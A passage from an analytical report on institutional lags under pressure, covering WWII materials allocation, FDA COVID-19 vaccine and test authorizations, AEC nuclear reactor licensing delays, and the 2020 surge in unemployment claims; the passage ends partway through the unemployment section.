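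The allotments came out of an estimate of actual supply, so declaring a contract urgent could not increase the amount of steel available. The plan also needed much less central knowledge than the one before it. Landon-Lane and Rockoff describe it as a retreat from detailed planning, since the board left most decisions to the agencies and contractors. The number of claimant agencies grew from seven at the start to fourteen by August 1943, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Interrelated Methods Distribution Materials and Fabricated Parts* (1943).

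The plan took eight months to go from announcement to full operation, even though its design hardly changed. Ferdinand Eberstadt, the investment banker who led the work, left files on the plan that deal almost entirely with staffing. Few people had experience of materials control, and fewer were willing to move to Washington. Industry also needed time to prepare for the paperwork. No emergency could shorten these tasks much, but a government could have started them earlier by training staff in advance.

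Disputes over authority also took time. In August 1942, the official in charge of petroleum asked for broader powers, and the government took four months to reconcile the affected agencies and issue a weaker order. In February 1943, three months after the announcement of the Controlled Materials Plan, a newspaper dispatch headed *Production in U.S.* quoted Nelson as "fighting for my life" against Army and Navy demands to abolish his board. Roosevelt created the Office of War Mobilization that May to settle such disputes from above.

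The lag therefore combined the different kinds of delay. Shortages prompted the government to look for a better system, and the search sped up once production lines were stopping. Recruitment and paperwork then limited how quickly it could put that system into practice. If the economy had run out of spare capacity a year earlier, the government would probably have started sooner, but it is hard to see why it would have hired staff any faster.

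It's also unclear how much harm the delay did. Most historians have credited the plan with rescuing war production. The writer Eliot Janeway noted that munitions output rose from about $30 billion in 1942 to almost $60 billion in 1943. Landon-Lane and Rockoff, one of whom had earlier shared the usual view, think the plan came too late to explain the rise. It was compulsory for only the second half of 1943, and by then the government was already starting to cut back munitions. They suggest that output was slow at first simply because factories take time to build, and that firms did much of the coordinating through the market, as in a gold rush.

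If they are right, the factories managed without a good control system for most of the time they needed one. That makes the government's lag less harmful than its length suggests, though the stopped production lines did real harm. It also means a large rise in output is poor evidence that the institution overseeing it has adapted.

### What the second attempt owed to the first

The United States had mobilized badly for the First World War. It entered the war in April 1917, but the War Industries Board, which was supposed to direct production, did not get strong powers until March 1918. American troops in France depended heavily on French and British guns and aircraft. Officials gave so many rail shipments priority in 1917 that the eastern lines jammed, and the government took over the railways that December. According to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures cited by Field, labour productivity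 in manufacturing was lower in 1919 than in 1914.

The armed forces spent much of the next twenty years preparing to do better. In 1924 the Army opened an Industrial College to teach officers about procurement and mobilization, and it had graduated just over 1,000 by the time it closed in December 1941. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Raw Materials Distribution*, from January 1943, said that controlling materials was not new to the Army and Navy. Eberstadt came to the War Production Board from the Army-Navy Munitions Board, which had worked on mobilization plans between the wars.

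The plans themselves had less influence. Bernard Baruch, who had headed the War Industries Board, wanted a single powerful agency under one executive to run the next war economy, and the War Resources Board recommended something similar in 1939. Roosevelt shelved its report. The system the government eventually settled on was much less centralized than Baruch's plan, and we can't know whether his agency would have worked sooner. The priority ratings of 1941 failed in much the same way as the railway priorities of 1917, even though some of the people involved knew that history well.

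After Pearl Harbor, the government took about 19 months to get the Controlled Materials Plan fully working. American involvement in the First World War lasted almost exactly that long, so a plan begun in April 1917 and developed at the same speed would have been ready around the armistice. In the Second World War, the government had already been mobilizing for a year and a half when the country entered, and the fighting continued for two more years after the plan was ready.

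## Emergency authorization of COVID-19 vaccines

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs, vaccines and medical tests companies may sell in the United States. In December 2020 it authorized a COVID-19 vaccine, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. According to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, no earlier American vaccine had come close to that speed. The authorization is probably the best-known recent case of an institution adapting unusually fast. But the FDA's own work took up only a small part of the eleven months, and the agency later reversed some quicker decisions it had made in spring 2020.

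### From genome to approval

New vaccines have commonly taken ten years or more to develop. The mumps vaccine, usually cited as the previous record, took about four years in the 1960s. Early in the pandemic, the government scientist Anthony Fauci predicted a COVID-19 vaccine in 12 to 18 months. POZ's *FDA Authorizes First US COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020) calls that prediction optimistic.

The first vaccine came from the American company Pfizer and the German company BioNTech. Most of the regulatory dates below come from *Summary Basis for Regulatory Action* (Naik, 2021), the FDA's account of its own review. Two scientific reviews, *Vaccine Development against COVID-19* and *RNA-Based COVID-19 vaccine candidates with clinical phase trials in progress*, give the trial's starting dates.

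| Date | Step | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2020 | Scientists publish the genome | |
| 22 April | The companies apply to begin testing on people in the US | 103 |
| 29 April | Their main trial begins | 7 |
| 27 July | Its large final stage begins | 89 |
| 9 November | First result, based on 94 infections | 105 |
| 18 November | Final result, based on 170 infections | 9 |
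| 20 November | The companies request emergency authorization | 2 |
| 11 December | The FDA grants it | 21 |
| 18 May 2021 | The FDA receives the application for full approval | 158 |
| 23 August 2021 | The FDA grants full approval | 97 |

The FDA took 21 of the 336 days between the release of the viral genome and authorization, or about 6 per cent. If it had granted the request the same day, the total would still have been more than ten months. Laboratory work and the trial accounted for most of the lag and most of the time saved.

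The review for full approval is easier to compare with normal practice. *FDA approves Comirnaty as first COVID vaccine* (Craven, 2021) reports that Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's vaccine centre, said the review took about 40 per cent of the usual time for an application of that size. He seems to have been comparing the 97 days it took with the 243 days between the application's arrival and the agency's target date of 16 January 2022. But 243 days is the target for a priority review, and a standard review takes about a year.

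Neither 21 nor 97 days measures how long the FDA needs to review a vaccine from scratch. By May 2021 its staff had already reviewed much of the trial data for the emergency decision. The companies had also begun submitting parts of the application on 6 May (Elekwachi, 2021, *COMIRNATY (COVID-19 vaccine, mRNA)*).

### Where the time was saved

Vaccine trials usually have three phases. Phase 1 looks for obvious harms in fewer than a hundred healthy volunteers, phase 2 tests doses and short-term side effects in up to a few hundred, and phase 3 tests whether the vaccine works in thousands. Companies tend to finish each phase before starting the next. Two told GAO that they do this partly to limit their financial risk, because the later phases are the most expensive and the earlier ones show whether they are worth paying for. Companies therefore accept much of the usual lag to avoid wasting money.

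In 2020 the companies overlapped the phases. Every company in the federal programme that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 had started it before completing phase 1. One company said it normally spends six months reviewing phase 2 data before starting phase 3, but this time took three weeks. At least half the companies began testing on people before they had finished certain animal studies. They relied on results from earlier vaccines made in the same way, or ran the animal studies alongside the human ones. All of them still collected early safety data from a small group before moving to a large one.

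Operation Warp Speed, the federal programme that supported six vaccines, also removed much of the financial reason for waiting. It had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020. Pfizer did not take federal money for its trial, but in July 2020 the government agreed to pay $1.95 billion for the first 100 million doses if the vaccine was authorized. Companies began making doses in bulk while the trials were still running, knowing they would have to throw the doses away if the vaccine failed.

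Early manufacturing did not speed up the authorization, but it allowed vaccinations to begin three days afterwards. Even so, production soon reached its limits. The programme's goal was 300 million doses, and the companies had released 63.7 million by the end of January 2021. One factory waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to arrive within a week. Money and urgency had shortened the trials much more than they had shortened the wait for glass vials and reactor bags.

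The FDA saved time by starting work before companies formally requested authorization. It asked for detailed manufacturing data at least a month before a request, and to be told within 24 hours of any interim result that might support one (Mezher, 2020, *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House*). The 21 days therefore leave out some of the work. Good Morning America's *FDA grants full approval Pfizer COVID-19 vaccine* reports that for full approval, the agency moved staff and postponed other tasks, and that Marks said they had worked around the clock.

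The epidemic also sped up its own study. A trial ends when enough volunteers have caught the disease for a difference between the vaccine and the placebo to show. Roughly,

time to a result = infections needed ÷ (number of volunteers × infection rate).

The final analysis included 162 infections among 17,511 people given a placebo and 8 among 17,411 given the vaccine, figures repeated in *Review of Covid-19 vaccine clinical trials*. The vaccinated group had about a twentieth as many infections, which is why the reported efficacy was 95 per cent. If the virus had been a tenth as common, about 17 of the same volunteers would have been infected over those months instead of 170, too few for the companies to report a result.

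Doubling the infection rate halves this part of the lag, so its elasticity is one. Unlike the triggered lags in the earlier sections, it shortens without anyone making a decision. The companies shortened it further by enlarging the trial from a planned 30,000 volunteers to more than 43,000.

No one can say how many months each of these changes saved, because they ran at the same time. A high infection rate, for example, would have helped much less if the phases had still run in sequence.

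Eleven months was also the fastest result of six attempts. The FDA authorized Moderna's vaccine a week after Pfizer's, Janssen's in February 2021, and Novavax's in July 2022. It never authorized the AstraZeneca or Sanofi vaccines. An estimate of how long a vaccine takes under pressure should count all six, which puts the median between 13 and 30 months. The government got a vaccine in eleven months because it had backed several designs without knowing which would work.

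### The two-month wait

The FDA would not authorize a vaccine until at least half of the vaccinated volunteers had been followed for two months after their last dose. Krause and Gruber (2020), both senior vaccine officials at the agency, explained why in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*. Harmful reactions plausibly due to a vaccine generally begin within six weeks, so two months leaves time for them to appear and for doctors to evaluate them. The antibodies the body makes first also fade within weeks, so a vaccine that relied on them might start to lose its effect in the second month.

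The White House wanted a lower standard. The FDA published the rule on 6 October, a day after reports that the White House had blocked it. Roll Call's *FDA releases high coronavirus vaccine standards despite White House resistance* (2020) noted that the rule would probably prevent an authorization before the election on 3 November. The agency did not insist on the exact number, and Marks said a median of seven weeks would have been acceptable.

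Two months was already shorter than the usual wait. The FDA generally requires at least six months of safety follow-up before it licenses a vaccine, and one trial of a shingles vaccine followed volunteers for a median of 3.9 years. The emergency standard moved most of the usual follow-up to after the vaccine was in use. The agency could therefore postpone the part of the wait set by custom, but not the part set by the immune system.

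The rule delayed the application by no more than eleven days, counting from the first result. When that result came out on 9 November, BioNTech (2020) announced that the companies would apply once they had reached the safety milestone. Pfizer (2020) reported on 18 November that they had reached it, and they applied two days later. The delay would have been longer if the companies had kept to an earlier plan to look at the data after 32 infections, which they dropped after discussions with the FDA.

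In a worse epidemic, infections would have accumulated faster, but the median volunteer would still have needed three weeks between doses and two months afterwards, or about twelve weeks in all, so the safety rule would have mattered more. Similarly, the imaginary regulator in the first section spent less time waiting when technology changed faster, but its drafting and hearings took just as long.

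A longer wait would not have revealed the rarest side effects either, because finding those takes more people. Health officials later counted 11.1 cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, per million doses of the Pfizer vaccine. At that rate, one would expect about half a case among the roughly 21,700 people vaccinated in the trial, and fewer because the trial excluded people with a history of such reactions. Researchers identified the raised risk of heart inflammation in young men and adolescent boys only after the vaccine was widely used. The authorization's main claims have held up well. The data behind the full approval showed 91 per cent efficacy over a longer follow-up.

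### Starting the clock earlier

Pfizer, BioNTech and Moderna had vaccine designs within days of seeing the genome, since most of the design already existed.

Coronaviruses enter cells using a spike protein that changes shape in the process. A vaccine works better if it presents the spike to the immune system in its earlier shape. In 2017, researchers working on MERS, a much deadlier relative of the COVID-19 virus, reported that they could hold its spike in that shape by replacing two of its amino acids with proline, which is stiff. Naik records the same two-proline change in the Pfizer vaccine. The change also worked in the COVID-19 virus's spike, although the two viruses share only about half of their genetic sequence.

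The vaccine delivers messenger RNA (mRNA), a set of instructions that the body's cells use to make the spike. Ordinary mRNA made in a laboratory provokes inflammation and produces little protein. In 2005 Katalin Karikó, Drew Weissman and colleagues showed that replacing some of its chemical letters with modified ones reduced inflammation, and later work found that this also increased protein production. The Pfizer vaccine uses such a substitution. Earlier experience with the method also let companies skip steps. One told GAO that it had more than ten animal toxicology studies from other vaccines of the same type and saw no need to repeat them.

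The legal power was also old. Congress created emergency use authorization in the Project BioShield Act of 2004, after the anthrax letters of 2001. It lets the FDA allow an unapproved product during a declared emergency if the product may be effective, its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks, and there is no adequate approved alternative. Without that power, Americans outside the trials might have waited another 255 days for full approval. Congress could have passed a new law sooner, and the companies might have applied for approval earlier, so 255 days is an upper estimate of the delay it prevented.

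| Start of the clock | Time to authorization |
|---|---|
| Genome published, 2020 | 11 months |
| MERS spike stabilized, 2017 | about 3 years |
| Modified mRNA reported, 2005 | about 15 years |
| Emergency authorization law, 2004 | about 16 years |

Measured from the earlier starting dates, the COVID-19 vaccine took about as long as vaccines usually do. That comparison is a little unfair, because the usual figure of ten years leaves out the earlier science those vaccines relied on. Scientists in 2005 also weren't working on a COVID-19 vaccine, and most of the years since then went to other work.

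Eleven months is a fair guide to how long a vaccine would take for another coronavirus, or for any virus whose weak point researchers already know, but it could be far too short for an unfamiliar one. In 1984 the American health secretary hoped to have an HIV vaccine ready for testing in about two years. More than forty years later there is still no licensed vaccine, despite great urgency and heavy funding. HIV mutates quickly and evades the immune system, so researchers have never had the equivalent of a stabilized spike to start from.

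### Tests and hydroxychloroquine

The FDA used the same emergency law on other products in 2020, with much worse results.

The first problem with emergency authorization was that it delayed access to tests, which it was meant to speed up. Once the government had declared an emergency in February, hospital and university laboratories needed the FDA's authorization to use virus tests they had developed themselves. The only test the agency had authorized by then came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and many of the kits had a faulty component. The FDA relaxed the requirement on 29 February, after the virus had spread for several weeks with very little testing.

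The agency took the opposite approach to antibody tests, which show whether someone has had the virus in the past. From 16 March it let companies sell them without any review if they checked the tests themselves and notified the FDA. Within two weeks 37 manufacturers had done so, and by the end of April 164 had, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA leaders recount flaws 2020's open-door policy for COVID-19 antibody tests*. Many of the tests worked badly. O'Reilly's *What you should know on FDA's new SARS-CoV-2 antibody test rules* notes that some carried fraudulent labels.

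On 4 May, seven weeks after opening the market, the FDA required commercial manufacturers to apply for authorization and set out how accurate their tests should be. Cleaning up the market took much longer. Quartz's *The FDA regrets flooding the market with COVID-19 antibody tests* counts 225 tests that the agency dropped, 15 companies that it sent warning letters, and 88 foreign firms whose imports it flagged for inspection.

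Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, the officials in charge of tests, called the March policy "flawed" in *The FDA's Experience with Covid-19 Antibody Tests* (2021). They thought the policy had allowed the problem to happen, though other things had contributed, including government officials who promoted the tests as a way to reopen the economy. According to RAPS's *CDER officials dissect early pandemic test guidance*, they wanted the government to have a system for evaluating tests in place before the next outbreak, so that independent laboratories could check a new test quickly and its maker wouldn't have to hunt for patient samples.

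Hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that President Trump had promoted as a treatment, followed a similar course. On 28 March the FDA authorized doctors to give it to some hospital patients with COVID-19 who couldn't join a trial. The FDA relied on laboratory work and small, weak studies of patients. In early June a large randomized trial in Britain found that the drug did not reduce deaths. The FDA revoked the authorization on 15 June, 79 days after granting it, because it had concluded that the drug was unlikely to work and could cause serious heart problems.

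| Product | Evidence when the FDA allowed it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Antibody tests | The makers' own checks | FDA required applications after 49 days |
| Hydroxychloroquine | Laboratory work and small studies | FDA revoked authorization after 79 days |
| Pfizer vaccine | Randomized trial of over 43,000 people | FDA gave full approval after 255 days |

Judged by waiting time alone, the antibody tests would be the greatest success of the three, because their review took no time. This is a clear example of the risk, described in the first section, that an overloaded institution will keep its lag down by abandoning checks.

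The agency and the law were the same throughout, so they can't explain the difference. One explanation is that the FDA demanded stronger evidence for vaccines than the law required. The law requires only that a product "may be effective", which a few small studies can satisfy. For vaccines, the FDA asked for clear and compelling results from a large trial, and it published that demand before any company had results. A vaccine would go to millions of healthy people, so a mistake would be harder to accept than with a drug given to the very ill. Officials had probably also learned from the spring. The FDA published its vaccine rules in October, after both reversals.

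The number of decisions mattered too. The vaccines were extremely urgent, but only three companies had an authorization by the end of February 2021, so the FDA could assign many people to each request. Hundreds of test makers sought authorization, and state unemployment offices had to handle a still larger surge of claims in the same months. An institution can usually speed up one important case by handling it before the others, but that doesn't help when every case is urgent.

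But volume alone didn't prevent good decisions. Shuren and Stenzel report in *Covid-19 Molecular Diagnostic Testing* that the FDA had authorized 163 diagnostic tests by 31 July. The agency had given test makers a template that set out what information to send and how to check that a test worked. It had no similar template ready for antibody tests in March.

### What else was delayed

Giving one case priority usually delays others. The clearest delay at the FDA was in its inspections of drug factories, many of which are in India and China. Congress's auditors reported in March 2021 that the agency had made only three foreign drug inspections between March and October 2020, compared with hundreds in the same months of earlier years. It had missed more than 1,000 of the inspections planned for the fiscal year.

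The FDA stopped most inspections because travel was unsafe or forbidden, and it would have had to do so even without the vaccine work. It used substitutes such as company records and reports from foreign regulators, but the auditors warned of a backlog that would outlast the pandemic. The effect of reassigning reviewers is harder to see, because a delay of some months in a drug reaching patients is easy to miss. Without an estimate of that effect, the 97-day review shows how fast the FDA can handle one application but is weak evidence of how fast it could handle all of them.

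### Fast review after the emergency

In June 2025 the FDA announced a scheme to make reviews of this length routine for selected drugs. A company that receives a Commissioner's National Priority Voucher can expect a decision within one to two months of submitting its final application, instead of the usual ten to twelve. The agency chose the first nine drugs that October, favouring those that met a national priority such as lower prices or manufacturing in the United States.

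Some of the methods were also used during the pandemic. Companies must send their manufacturing data and draft labels at least 60 days before the final application, and senior officials from different offices meet to decide together instead of passing the file from one office to the next. Early submission may well be sensible, but the advertised time leaves out the two months or more of possible review that it allows. Comparing that time directly with the usual ten to twelve months exaggerates the time saved.

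The agency announced its first approval under the scheme in December 2025, for a long-established antibiotic that a company planned to make in the United States. Such a drug is much easier to review than a new medicine. Reuters reported in January 2026 that the FDA had delayed some of the other reviews after its scientists raised safety concerns. The delays are reassuring in that they suggest reviewers could still pause a review, but they also show that a short target doesn't make the evidence easier to judge.

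The vouchers would also lose their value, like the A-1 ratings of 1941, if most applications carried one. The FDA would then need more reviewers or lower standards to finish reviews in two months. A forecast that artificial intelligence will multiply the number of drug candidates makes this a practical concern.

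## Nuclear reactor licensing, 1965–1975

In the mid-1960s, American power companies began ordering nuclear reactors faster than the government could check them. Each reactor needed a construction permit from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) before building began and an operating licence before the plant ran. The AEC was also responsible for promoting nuclear power. Over the next decade, the time it took to review a permit grew from about a year to almost three, a court made it reassess plants it had already approved, and Congress broke it up.

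### The rush of orders

In 1963 General Electric agreed to build a 515-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price of $66 million. It expected to lose money but hoped to start a market, and Westinghouse soon made similar offers. Utilities also bought reactors because they had begun trading electricity with one another, which made very large plants easier to justify, and because coal plants were being criticized for air pollution. Walker and Wellock's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* (2010), written for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives sales of four reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966, 31 in 1967 and 17 in 1968. One General Electric official said the boom had exceeded "even the most optimistic estimates".

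Reactor designs also grew from 500 to 800 to 1,000 megawatts within a few years, although nobody had experience running one much above 200. Manufacturers scaled up from smaller designs, as they had done with coal plants since the early 1950s. By the late 1960s they could see that scaling up was working less well than they had hoped for both nuclear and coal plants.

Operating experience with large reactors came slowly because the reactors had to be built first. Oyster Creek began operating in 1969, six years after it was ordered. In those six years the AEC issued permits for 38 larger reactors, 28 of them between 800 and 1,100 megawatts. The wait for operating experience was nearly fixed, so when orders sped up, the AEC had to make many more decisions before it had that experience.

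### More applications, and more work in each

Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 per cent, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent. The average employee therefore had almost five times as many cases. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history, the AEC lacked enough qualified people, and the average permit review lengthened from about a year to more than 18 months.

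Two studies from 1979 give figures for each year. Ehrlich's *Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction*, a paper for the Congressional Budget Office, groups reviews by the year the AEC issued the permit. Cohen's *Innovation and Atomic Energy* groups them by the year the utility applied.

| Year | Applications filed | Average review of those applications, months | Permits issued | Average review behind those permits, months |
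|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 16 | 13 | 5 | 7 |
| 1967 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 10 |
| 1968 | 12 | 23 | 23 | 14 |
| 1969 | 11 | 28 | 7 | 18 |
| 1970 | 17 | 38 | 14 | 20 |
| 1971 | 12 | 35 | 4 | 21 |
| 1972 | 6 | 24 | 14 | 35 |
| 1973 | 24 | 27 | 14 | 34 |
| 1974 | 40 | – | 9 | 31 |
| 1975 | 9 | – | 9 | 26 |

The two sets of averages peak in different years because a utility that applied in 1970 typically waited until 1973 for its permit. The wait was short early in the boom. Northern States Power ordered a 545-megawatt reactor for Monticello, Minnesota, in August 1966 and got its permit in ten months, according to Atomic Insights' *Ten months to obtain an AEC construction permit*.

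The number of applications can't by itself explain the longer reviews. Utilities filed about as many in 1973 as in 1967, but the 1973 applications took twice as long to review, and the slowest group was the 17 filed in 1970. The AEC also issued permits at a lower rate, with 23 in 1968 but only 25 in total from 1969 to 1971, when utilities filed 40 applications.

This was partly because each application had become harder to review. A larger core gives off more heat after it shuts down, so the staff had to work out whether the safety systems could still handle it. Utilities also wanted to build nearer to cities, which meant relying less on distance to protect the public and more on emergency equipment. If three times as many applications arrive and each takes 50% more work, the total work is four and a half times as large. The queueing formula in the first section leaves out the increase in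 work per application because it holds the average constant.

Experience also added to the work. A staff member told Cohen that the more reviewers learned about what could go wrong, the more they had to check. A safety reviewer who learns about a new kind of failure has to look for it in every later application. Bomber plants in the Second World War, by contrast, needed fewer hours per plane with practice.

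The reviews would have taken even longer if the AEC had settled every safety question before construction. According to Ehrlich, only 30 to 35 per cent of a reactor's design existed when the AEC reviewed the construction permit application. The AEC could issue a permit with safety questions still open and return to them before granting the operating licence. This let utilities start building sooner, but they risked getting the answers only after construction was under way.

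### Emergency core cooling

The most serious open question was what would happen if a large pipe broke and a reactor lost its cooling water. The fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so an emergency system has to flood the core before it melts. With small reactors, experts were confident that the containment building around the reactor would hold in the radioactivity even if the core melted. In 1966 the AEC's independent safety advisers warned that a large core might melt through the concrete floor. A task force reported in October 1967 that a meltdown was improbable, but that containment could fail if the emergency cooling failed. Public safety now depended heavily on cooling systems that had been tested very little.

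The AEC had been planning a reactor to test emergency cooling systems since the early 1960s. Weak management, a design change and a shortage of money kept delaying it, and the AEC moved some of its funds to the fast breeder, a more advanced reactor meant to produce its own fuel. Preliminary tests took place in late 1970 and early 1971 on an electrically heated model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches for a real one. About 90 per cent of the emergency water ran out through the break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in so many ways that this didn't prove the real systems would fail. But the engineers hadn't expected the result, which cast doubt on their methods for predicting what would happen in a real accident.

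The AEC now acted within months. It withheld the results from the congressional committee that oversaw it, asked a task force to report within a month, and decided to publish interim rules before the task force had finished. It announced the rules in June 1971. In effect, they limited how much heat a reactor could generate, so some plants would have to run at lower power. Critics called the rules vague, and some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories had similar doubts. The AEC then held public hearings, which began in early 1972, took up 135 days over a year and a half, and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The final rule made small but important changes to the interim rules.

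The AEC issued its first rule about half a year after the tests, then took about two more years to deal with the objections. By then, roughly seven years had passed since its advisers' warning. Measuring only the lag from the tests to the first rule could make this look like compressed adaptation. From 1967 to 1972, by Ehrlich's count, the AEC issued 76 construction permits.

New rules therefore reached plants that utilities had already designed, partly built or finished. Consolidated Edison closed its Indian Point 1 reactor in 1974 because it didn't want to pay for a new emergency cooling system. At the Brunswick plant in North Carolina, the AEC ordered cooling towers that required the owner to redesign and rebuild many other parts. Cohen found only two major safety changes that the regulator had imposed industry-wide on existing plants by 1978. However, no application had got through review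 without changes on paper.

### Calvert Cliffs

The National Environmental Policy Act, which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their actions. The AEC read the law narrowly. It would rely on other agencies' assessments, would consider environmental issues at a hearing only if someone raised them, and would not start doing so until March 1971. AEC officials thought nuclear plants were cleaner than coal plants. They also feared much longer reviews when the staff was already "all but overwhelmed" by applications.

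Environmentalists sued over the Calvert Cliffs plant, then under construction on Chesapeake Bay. On 23 July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's reading of the law made "a mockery of the Act". The AEC now had to do environmental reviews of plants that were operating, under construction or waiting for a permit. At the start of 1972 it had 60 such projects to review, according to an AEC statement in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 5*. The average review time for newly issued permits rose from 21 months in 1971 to 35 in 1972.

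The AEC got the environmental reviews under control fairly quickly. Under a new chairman, James Schlesinger, it announced within five weeks that it would not appeal the ruling. In June 1972 Congress, worried about power shortages, allowed it for about a year to issue temporary operating licences without an environmental review. The AEC later reported that it had cut the average environmental review for a construction permit to less than ten months. Ehrlich's figures also show a fall, from 24 months for applications filed in 1970 to 11 for those filed in 1972 and 14 for 1973.

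Safety reviews got faster only briefly, averaging 26 months for applications filed in 1970, 17 for the small group filed in 1972, and 24 for the much larger group filed in 1973. One likely reason they differed from environmental reviews is that the court had made clear what an environmental review required, so the AEC could assign people and write procedures for it. Safety reviewers needed to know how a thousand-megawatt core would behave in an accident, and more people and better procedures wouldn't supply that knowledge.

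### The break-up of the AEC

Critics had long objected that the AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1956 it gave a permit to an experimental breeder reactor near Detroit and Toledo, even though its safety advisers thought there wasn't enough information to judge the reactor safe. Congressional staff then studied whether to split the agency and advised against it, mainly because they doubted that a purely regulatory body could recruit enough qualified people.

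Congress divided the AEC in 1974. Distrust of it had grown for years, but the Arab oil embargo of 1973 made the split more urgent because Nixon wanted an agency that could concentrate on licensing reactors. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened in January 1975, about 18 years after the congressional study. This looks like a triggered lag, though the trigger was largely a fuel shortage whose timing did not depend on the state of reactor regulation.

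The NRC also began work just as the boom was ending. Energy prices had risen, utilities had cut their forecasts of demand, and they cancelled more reactors than they ordered in both 1975 and 1976. Yet reviews for permits issued in 1977 took an average of 39 months. GAO (1977) found that the NRC's efforts to save time, such as encouraging standard designs, had achieved less than expected, partly because of delays in state approval.

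### Load, lawsuits or conflict of interest?

The average review for a new permit grew from 7 months in 1966 to 20 months in 1970, before the Calvert Cliffs ruling. The nuclear industry tended to blame its opponents for the delays, and the environmental law clearly did add to them. The ruling can explain much of the 14-month jump in 1972, but not the increase before 1970.

The overload also helped cause the lawsuit. The AEC wrote weak environmental rules partly to spare its staff, the court rejected them, and the staff then had to review dozens of plants at once. Better staffing in 1970 might have prevented some of the 1972 backlog.

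Cohen compared 92 permit cases to test whether opponents were causing delay. Reviews took about 11 months longer when opponents questioned how the plant would cope with an emergency, and about 6 months longer when they challenged its environmental review. Procedural challenges, such as claims that the hearing board was biased, added no measurable delay. Opponents usually lost, and hearing boards dismissed all 18 challenges about emergencies on the grounds that such questions belonged in a general rule. If opponents had been deliberately obstructing, their procedural challenges should have lengthened reviews, so Cohen's conclusion that the delays came mainly from the regulator's own uncertainty about safety seems reasonable.

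The same study offers some support for workload as a cause. After adjustment for the issues opponents raised, applications filed in 1972 took about 5 months longer than those filed in 1966, and those filed in 1973, a busier year, took about 10 months longer. But these estimates are imprecise, and some of the 1973 applications were delayed when the NRC stopped issuing permits for three months in 1976 after another court ruling.

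The AEC's conflict of interest probably harmed research most. If the AEC had paid for the cooling tests earlier, its reviewers would have had more answers when the large designs arrived. But its wish to promote nuclear power also gave it a reason to issue permits quickly, so the conflict could have lengthened or shortened reviews overall. Reviews didn't become reliably shorter after Congress separated promotion from regulation, although many of the applications dated from before the split.

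None of these explanations accounts for most of the delay after a permit is issued. Ehrlich found that reactors under construction in August 1977 were running 26 months late on average. Weaker electricity demand and trouble raising money accounted for about 12 of those months, and the NRC for no more than two. The time from application to operation is therefore a poor measure of the regulator's lag.

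### How far below zero?

The caseload grew sevenfold while review time rose from 12 months to 18, which implies an elasticity of about −0.2. If we start from Ehrlich's 7 months in 1966 and end at 20 months in 1970, the elasticity is closer to −0.5. Even at −0.2, the amount of change during one lag rose more than tenfold, rather than the sevenfold it would have risen with a fixed lag, because the pace and the lag both increased.

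These elasticities are smaller in magnitude than the −9 in the first section for an office at 90 per cent of capacity. An office that close to its limit could not have taken on almost five times as much work per person without a far larger backlog. The AEC must have had a lot of slack in 1965, had many easy cases in its caseload, or spent less time on each case. It also put off difficult questions until the operating licence stage. Review times therefore understate the overload, which also led to weak environmental rules and hurried rules on core cooling.

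*Uranium Triangle* (2022) suggests that reviewers spent at least part of the extra time finding real problems, which improved safety. It found that a reactor whose operating-licence review took 1 per cent longer had about 0.4 per cent fewer reportable safety events each month. At that rate, a review 50 per cent longer would mean about 15 per cent fewer events. The reactors may have differed in other ways, however, and the study doesn't cover construction permits.

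Hiring earlier can keep the elasticity closer to zero. In the early 2000s the NRC added staff for another wave of applications it expected, and Congress raised its budget by two-thirds, according to the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026). The wave never came. The AEC had the opposite problem in 1965, when almost nobody foresaw how many reactors utilities would order. More reviewers would have shortened the queue, but they would still have had to judge thousand-megawatt designs before anyone had run a reactor that size.

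## Unemployment benefit offices in 2020

Americans who lose their jobs apply for unemployment benefits through state offices that operate under federal rules. In March 2020, as the pandemic closed businesses, new claims rose more than twentyfold in two weeks. Unlike the FDA, which had only a few vaccine applications to review, the benefit offices had millions of urgent cases at once. Congress created new benefits within days, but the offices took weeks or months to pay many people and lost large sums to fraud.

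### The surge in claims

| Week | New claims |
|---|---|
| Average week in 2019 | 218,000 |
| Worst week of the 2007–2009 recession, March 2009 | 665,000 |
| Previous record, October 1982 | 695,000 |
| Ending 14 March 2020 | 282,000 |
| Ending 21 March 2020 | 3,307,000 |
| Ending 28 March 2020 | 6,867,000 |
| Ending 4 April 2020 | 6,606,000 |

The last two figures come from the Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2020), as published that April. The 2019 average comes from Haver Analytics' *U.S. Initial Claims for Unemployment Insurance Double to 6.6 Million* (2020), the 1982 record from Michigan Public (2020), and the peak of the earlier recession from NIC's *Jobless Claims Doubled to Historic High of 6.6 million*. The 2020 peak was about 31 times the 2019 average and almost ten times the 1982 record.

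### Payments on time

A federal rule, which J. J. Keller reproduces, requires states to make 87 per cent of first payments on time. In states where claimants first serve an unpaid waiting week, the deadline is 14 days after the first week for which benefits are due. In other states, it is 21 days after that week. Almost every state dropped its waiting week during the pandemic, and most comparisons use 21 days.

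| Period | Where | Share of first payments within 21 days |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | Average of states | about 93% |
| January–March 2020 | Six audited states | 82–96%, depending on the state |
| March 2020 | Maryland | over 97% |
| June 2020 | Maryland | 14% |
| Autumn 2020 | Maryland | 28% |
| April 2020–September 2021 | Six audited states together | 70% |
| June 2021 | Average of states | about 62% |

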